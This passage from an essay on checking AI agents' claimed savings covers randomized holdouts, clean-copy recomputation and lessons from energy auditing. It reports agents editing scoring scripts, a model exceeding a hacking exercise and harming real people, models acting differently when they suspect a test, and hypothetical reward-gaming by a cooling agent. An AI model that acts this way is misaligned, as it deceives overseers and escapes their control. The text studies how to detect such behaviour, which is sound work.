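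A company could try the same idea with an AI vendor. The vendor would estimate how long each task would take by hand, engineers would do a random share of the tasks without the agent, and the vendor would pay a penalty for errors in its estimates. The vendor can't make the engineers slower, so the cancellation would not occur. But the scheme relies on rare calls, and a company wants a useful agent to do most of the work. If the agent does 90% of the tasks and the vendor earns $100 per hour saved, the vendor profits most by exaggerating its estimates by 900 × λ hours. Limiting the exaggeration to half an hour would require a penalty that charges the vendor $14,400 for an honest four-hour error.

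### Leaving some cases without the agent

A randomized holdout is a group of cases randomly chosen to be handled without the agent. Its outcomes serve as the baseline, so nobody has to predict one. Changes that affect cases with and without the agent equally, such as harder bugs or faster servers, need no adjustment. Both groups also include cases that would have succeeded anyway, so the difference in their outcomes reflects only what the agent added.

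Chance also makes the two groups differ slightly, so the overseer needs enough cases to see past it. A common rule is

n = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

where n is the number of cases in each group. It gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If tasks take 100 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 40, the variance is 1,600. To detect an improvement of 10%, or 10 minutes, the overseer needs 16 × 1,600 ÷ 100 = 256 tasks in each group.

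| Improvement to detect | Cases per group if the standard deviation is 40% of the mean | Cases per group if it equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 400 |
| 10% | 256 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 1,024 | 6,400 |
| 2% | 6,400 | 40,000 |

If the agent really saves 10 minutes a task, the company loses about 43 hours of work by withholding it from 256 tasks. Larger claimed savings take far fewer tasks to test. A vendor that says its agent halves the time could test that claim with around ten tasks in each group, though a careful overseer would use more in case one of them was unusual. Tests that measure sales need far larger groups, because most website visitors buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

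*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial in which 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of the site from May to September 2026. About 2.6 million saw no agent and 5.6 million could chat with Javo, a sales agent. On the 85 sites that sell directly, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). That figure includes everyone who could chat with Javo, although only 8% of them sent it a message. Comparing only visitors who messaged the agent with those who had no agent would have credited Javo with purchases by people who had arrived ready to buy.

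Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. Under the study's design, Javo could convert up to 10% fewer chatting visitors into customers than human sales staff did and still count as no worse, but the results use a limit of 7%. Javo passes either way, since the confidence interval goes down only to −5%, but readers can't tell which limit came first, which a registration could show. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with an agent built on a general-purpose model. That would mean the other agent lowered revenue by about 6% compared with having no agent, which also needs explaining.

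Alibaba tested a customer-service agent on its own staff in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats by 647 workers, of whom 302 supervised the agent and 345 worked without it. The agent handled only standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Chats became shorter on average, so a vendor paid for speed could have reported a clear success. Customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem, but they gave substantially lower ratings in the chats that the agent was eligible to handle.

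Workers with the agent also paid more attention to the chats it did not handle. If Alibaba had randomly assigned chats instead of workers, the holdout chats would have received that benefit too, and the comparison would not have measured it. But assigning workers requires more chats, because one worker's chats resemble each other. With 1,000 chats per worker and only 1% of the variation due to differences between workers, the overseer needs about 11 times as many chats as the formula gives.

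The meaning of a result depends on what the holdout group gets instead of the agent. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized experiments on seven uses of AI in online retail. The holdout got pre-programmed replies in one experiment and human agents in another, so the same AI could look much better in the first than in the second. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent that helps administrators manage access rules in Microsoft's Entra software. Its holdout could use web searches and other AI tools, which makes the baseline realistic for a buyer who already has them. The study also accounted for people who gave up on hard tasks. For some tasks, the researchers estimated how much longer the holdout would have needed to match the other group's accuracy.

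People can still undermine a holdout. Developers in METR's study kept back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. The groups with and without the agent can also compete for the same stock. Suppose a hotel would have filled 50 rooms from each group, and its agent moves five bookings from one group to the other. The count becomes 55 to 45, so the agent appears to have added ten bookings even though the hotel's total is still 100. A vendor might also supply its best model during the trial and a cheaper one afterwards. Alibaba gave its agent to all workers the day after the experiment ended, so it had no holdout to reveal later changes. A company could notice such changes if it permanently kept a few percent of cases without the agent.

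### Running both versions again

With software, the overseer can often measure the baseline directly. It keeps an untouched copy of the original program, takes only the changed code from the agent, and times both versions with its own clock, on new inputs and on a machine the agent can't write to. An agent gains nothing by slowing down its copy of the original program or editing the timing program in its workspace, because the overseer never uses those files.

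Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested how much protection this gives. Their agents had to improve programs that learn to judge credit risk, recognise images or detect the sentiment of a sentence. The scoring script was in the same folder as the code the agents were improving. The researchers compared its score with one from a clean copy, logged which files each run opened, and repeated the experiment under four levels of protection. They ran scripted attacks to find out what was possible, and also ran ordinary agents they had asked only to improve the score.

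| Protection | Scripted attack: changing the score calculation | Scripted attack: reading the test data | Ordinary agents: compromised runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% succeed | 100% succeed | 50% |
| Score comes from a clean copy | 0% | 100% succeed | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% succeed | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents tried to change the score calculation in half of their runs and never opened the test data during training. An overseer who had watched only these agents might have locked the score calculation but left the test data open to the scripted attack. Runs in which the agent changed nothing triggered no false accusations. The two scores still differed in a few of these runs (7 of 120 with one model and 4 of 120 with the other), so a mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

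The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. Both language models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, are small and old, and the researchers counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so the figure would also be 50% if one design always edited the script and the other never did. The effect of the clean copy doesn't depend on how often agents tamper, because editing an unused file cannot change the score.

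Using the clean copy made the ordinary agents' runs about 25% to 31% longer, and runs in which the agent changed nothing about 2% longer. Atinafu and Cohen did not test attacks on the operating system, and their logs may not record files that an agent opens through a separate program. Recomputation also doesn't stop an agent from using tricks inside the submitted code, such as storing the answers to predictable tests, and it can't show whether the customer would have installed a faster program anyway.

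### Matching remedies to failures

Most remedies work on only some of the failures, so an overseer usually needs to combine them. A company buying a coding agent might archive its old program, hold out a random share of tasks and rerun the accepted speedups itself.

| Failure | What addresses it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error in the baseline | A large enough holdout; a well-matched comparison group; for software, rerunning the original program | Archiving, which preserves the error; self-reporting by someone who cannot predict the baseline |
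| Baseline inflation | Archiving before the agent knows the measure; an outside standard; a holdout; penalties, which limit it | A comparison group, if the claimant's own past stays in the formula |
| One-sided adjustment | A holdout or comparison group, for changes that affect both groups; adjustment rules archived in advance, for changes that someone foresaw | Rechecking only the adjustments that the claimant lists |
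| Assumed values | Measuring the assumed quantity, in a holdout where possible | Archiving the assumption; a comparison group whose results use the same assumption |
| Missing additionality | A holdout; an outside standard, in part | Archiving; self-reporting; recomputation; a comparison group, if participants had already decided to act |
| Tampering with the measurement | Recomputation from clean code, with the test data out of the agent's reach | A holdout or archived baseline, if the agent can edit the new results |

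## Does the lesson from energy carry over to AI agents?

Anyone who uses these remedies on AI agents is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. An AI agent's outcome claim has the same form as a claim of energy savings.
2. The failures seen in energy come from that form and from the payments attached to it, not from anything peculiar to buildings.
3. The remedies work for the same reason in both fields.
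4. They still work when the claimant is more capable than the overseer.

An AI system that runs a data centre's cooling and reports the energy it saved is a good test of all four, because it belongs to both fields. Google already uses AI to control cooling in its data centres, and other companies are developing similar systems. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a trial, due to start in July 2026, of software that predicts how hot the servers will get and adjusts the cooling to match.

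### How one cooling agent earned its 9% and 13%

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a live test by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane. An AI agent ran the cooling plant at a university and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its learning algorithm was similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the agent read about 50 measurements, such as water temperatures and flow rates. Within limits agreed with the building managers, it then chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy.

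The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller. It alternated daily with the agent for three months at each site, so that both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers dropped the two hours after each handover, when the plant might still be responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

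Few energy projects have a baseline this good. The researchers could measure energy use without the agent every other day instead of predicting it from old bills. Engineers had also tuned the rule-based controller before the test. If that tuning had saved 5% and the agent had then saved 9% of what remained, a vendor comparing the agent's results with last year's bills would have claimed that the agent saved about 14%.

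The two figures are less reliable as forecasts for a whole year. The agent saved more in cool weather and at low load, and the tests ran between seasons. Savings also grew during the test, which could be due to learning, software fixes or cooler weather. Luo and colleagues could not separate these causes because they had no accurate simulator and each comparison would have needed its own long trial.

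The method should work at least as well in a data centre, where demand for cooling reportedly tends to be steadier. But the size of the saving would still depend on how good the old controller was. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that learned controllers cut cooling costs by low double-digit percentages against manually configured baselines, and that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

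### Work that happens only once

The cooling agent's claim has the same form as a contractor's, and so do many claims about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the US Senate about one of these. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Claude made the code that trains a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Anyone with the original code can time the baseline for both claims.

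The objection to the first premise is that many AI tasks have no earlier system to use as a baseline. The university could switch its old controller back on, but a company that asks an agent to write its first tax calculator has no earlier calculator to compare it with.

This rules out a measured baseline for an individual task, but not for a large number of similar tasks. If a company has 400 small programs to write, it can use a random half of them as a holdout. It still won't know what the agent saved on any one program, such as the tax calculator, but it can pay for the average saving across all the tasks the agent did. GitHub's rewrite is harder because GitHub had no large set of similar rewrites to compare. For a single large project, someone has to do part of the work twice or accept an estimate. The first premise is therefore weakest for big one-off projects, which make the most impressive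 announcements, but it holds for work that repeats and for programs that can be timed.

### Courts, reputations and rewards

The same failures occur outside building energy, which supports the second premise. Refrigerant factories made extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it, and a benchmark's best AI-written kernels looked fast because the reference they were compared with was running in a slow mode.

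An honest agent can also report a false saving. Suppose a data centre's servers use 1,000 kWh an hour and its cooling uses 300. The agent lets the room get warmer, which cuts the cooling to 250 kWh, but the fans inside the servers speed up and use another 40. The agent reports a saving of 50 kWh, or 17% of the cooling energy, but the whole site has saved only 10 kWh, or less than 1%. The industry's usual measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness, also makes the change look better than it is. This measure is the site's total energy divided by the energy the servers use, and it improves from 1.30 to 1.24, partly because the servers are now using more.

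But the risk of losing a lawsuit or the next customer can deter a contractor from exaggerating, while a trained agent responds to its reward. A fine from FERC would not deter a cooling controller. The company that sells the controller still has to answer to courts and customers, but it may not know what the controller has learned to do.

Energy claims went wrong even though the people making them risked legal action and damage to their reputations. Removing those deterrents should not make AI agents' claims more honest, but it does make the energy record a poor guide to how often agents will make false claims. A factory manager might worry about prison, and an agent is unlikely to have learned anything equivalent.

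An agent's reward can also be safer than a contractor's payment. Luo and colleagues rewarded their agent for using less energy. The reward formula didn't include a baseline, so the agent had nothing to gain from making Trane's controller look less efficient. Only the people reporting the 9% and 13% savings needed a baseline. If a vendor rewarded the agent for its reported savings instead, the agent would gain from raising the baseline as well as from cutting its own energy use.

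A badly timed reward could have a similar effect even if it isn't calculated from a baseline. Suppose the rule-based controller uses 10,000 kWh a day and the agent 9,000, a saving of 10%. If the agent's reward stops at midnight, the agent can leave 500 kWh of cooling for the rule-based controller to do the next morning. The daily totals become 8,500 and 10,500, and the apparent saving rises to 19%. Excluding the two hours after the handover would remove the extra work from the baseline, but the agent would still get credit for skipping it, and the apparent saving would be over 15%. Sorting hours by cooling load, as in the real test, should correct most of this error, because hours in which the agent does less cooling are compared with other low-load hours. Requiring the same water and room temperatures at every handover would be simpler.

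### Running the same task twice

The third premise is the easiest to defend, because random holdouts and archived baselines work for reasons that aren't specific to energy. A random holdout works because chance decides which cases the agent gets, and an archived baseline works because the agent can't change it.

Software has an advantage over buildings because an overseer can repeat the same task without the agent. Before the agent starts work, the overseer can save a complete copy of the files, programs and inputs, then later restore it and have an engineer or an older model do the task. A hot Tuesday in July with 300 people in the office can't be repeated, so the cooling test had to use similar days instead.

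A simulator can test two controllers on the same simulated building with identical weather and servers, so comparing them requires no adjustments. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent trained to cool a simulated data centre, which improved on the simulator's built-in controller by 22%. That figure applies to a real site only if the simulator is accurate and the site's present controller is about as good as the built-in one.

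Rerunning software from a saved copy has limits too. The copy restores the files, but an engineer who has read the agent's solution can't forget it, so the rerun needs someone who hasn't seen it. The copy also doesn't restore websites, prices or customers, which matters if the agent was selling hotel rooms or searching the internet.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An overseer who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five runs that chance would still be 31%,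 and it would take 13 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Measuring savings also requires repeated runs. If an older model serves as the baseline, the overseer should run it many times and use the average, because otherwise a vendor could pick its worst run.

### When the agent suspects a test

Overseers in energy already deal with claimants who know more than they do. A school board can't judge a chiller itself, but it can hire an engineer as good as the contractor's. If an AI agent becomes better at its work than any available person, the overseer won't be able to hire anyone as good as the agent.

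A capable agent may also recognise a check and behave differently during it. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within months.

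An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an overseer only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. An earlier experiment, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*, also suggests that test awareness affects behaviour. When researchers removed signs of it from a model's written reasoning, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

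By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false objective made them substantially worse. So a safety test can also make an agent look less trustworthy than it is in real use.

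This finding offers little reassurance about outcome claims, because an agent usually knows what its overseer is measuring, as a cooling agent knows that energy matters. It is unclear how much of an agent's good behaviour depends on believing that someone is checking, and even specialists with full access disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, even though Anthropic found that it shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts.

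Overseers can avoid part of the problem by checking real work instead of staging tests. If a company picks 50 finished jobs at random after the agent has delivered them, the agent can't have behaved better on those 50 than on the rest, because nobody had chosen them while it was working. The agent might be honest on every job because any of them could be checked, but that is the result the company wants.

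A holdout is even safer, because the agent isn't involved in the cases used as the baseline. A data centre could return its cooling to the old controller on one randomly chosen day in ten, indefinitely. If the agent saves 10%, this uses about 1% more cooling energy than running the agent every day, and the agent would have to perform well on all the other days to keep its reported saving.

Neither method protects an overseer from a trick that the check can't detect. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary speed task with known flaws, the model tuned its program to the test's inputs and did an unusual amount of work outside the timed section. Timing a random sample of such jobs the same way would confirm every false speedup in the sample.

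The fourth premise is therefore true for some remedies but doubtful for others. Random assignment, an archived baseline and a meter out of the agent's reach don't require the overseer to understand what the agent did. The overseer does need that understanding to negotiate a non-routine adjustment or decide whether a shortcut is legitimate, and a more capable agent could win those arguments even when it is wrong. Another AI model may help the overseer judge. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a weaker model gets better at monitoring a stronger agent if it has more computing time, can read the agent's reasoning and can ask it follow-up questions. But the overseer would then be judging the agent by its steps again.

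### Results or steps

The case for outcome-based oversight is that people often know what they want but not how best to get it. Luo and colleagues argue that energy use is a natural reward for a cooling agent, while rules that work well in all weather are slow and hard to write. Their agent sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than the rules called for. The towers used more power but produced colder water, so the chillers used less and the plant saved energy overall. An inspector who reviewed the agent's commands one at a time could have taken the extra tower power for a mistake.

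Proponents of process-based oversight care more about what happens before the result arrives. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) argues that watching an agent's actions and outputs can reveal mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies in time for a person or an automatic safeguard to step in. A monthly energy report comes too late to stop servers overheating early in the month. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for reading a model's written reasoning, a practice OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour.

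Results alone can hide serious misconduct. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that was impossible because of a setup error. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. An auditor who saw only the score would have counted this as an ordinary failure.

A results check misses some problems only because it measures the wrong result. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, compares AI controllers with a fixed set of published control rules. One AI controller used 13% less power to cool the servers, but kept temperatures in the ideal range 65% of the time, compared with 77% under the rules. Another, which could also adjust the valves, saved 10% and stayed in range 77% of the time. A contract that paid only for power savings would have paid more for the first controller, which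 was worse overall. Adding a temperature requirement fixes this without anyone having to read logs.

Logs lack a baseline, and the reasoning written in them can also be incomplete or misleading. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. The method found signs that models suspected a test, but didn't write this down, in 26% of coding benchmarks and less than 1% of normal use. After the hacking incident, AISI's investigators recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepted this reasoning might have let the attack through.

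For the data centre, the two approaches compare as follows:

| What happens | Energy meter, with the old controller on random days | Log of readings, commands and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds an unfamiliar way to save energy | Counts the saving | May look like a mistake |
| A mild month lowers everyone's energy use | Gives the agent no credit | Can't separate the weather's effect from the agent's |
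| The servers run too hot | Counts a saving, unless the contract also limits temperature | Shows the temperatures |
| The agent opens files it has no permission to use | Misses it | Shows it, if the agent can't edit the log |

Using both covers most of these gaps. The cooling test partly did this, since the agent had to minimise energy use while staying within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the plant's readings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short.

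Combining checks helps less when they miss the same false claims. Suppose a results check misses 20% of false claims and a process check misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 6% of false claims get past both. If the process check misses every false claim that the results check misses, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. For careless errors, the figure is probably closer to 6%. A capable agent that knows about both checks could look for false claims that pass both, which would push the figure toward 20%.

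Rewarding an agent for a clean log would make this worse, because the log would become another score to raise. An overseer can avoid that by rewarding the measured result and using the log only to stop dangerous actions, start investigations and withhold rewards. The threat of losing a reward still gives the agent some reason to keep its log looking clean, so the log should record what the agent did as well as what it wrote about its reasons.
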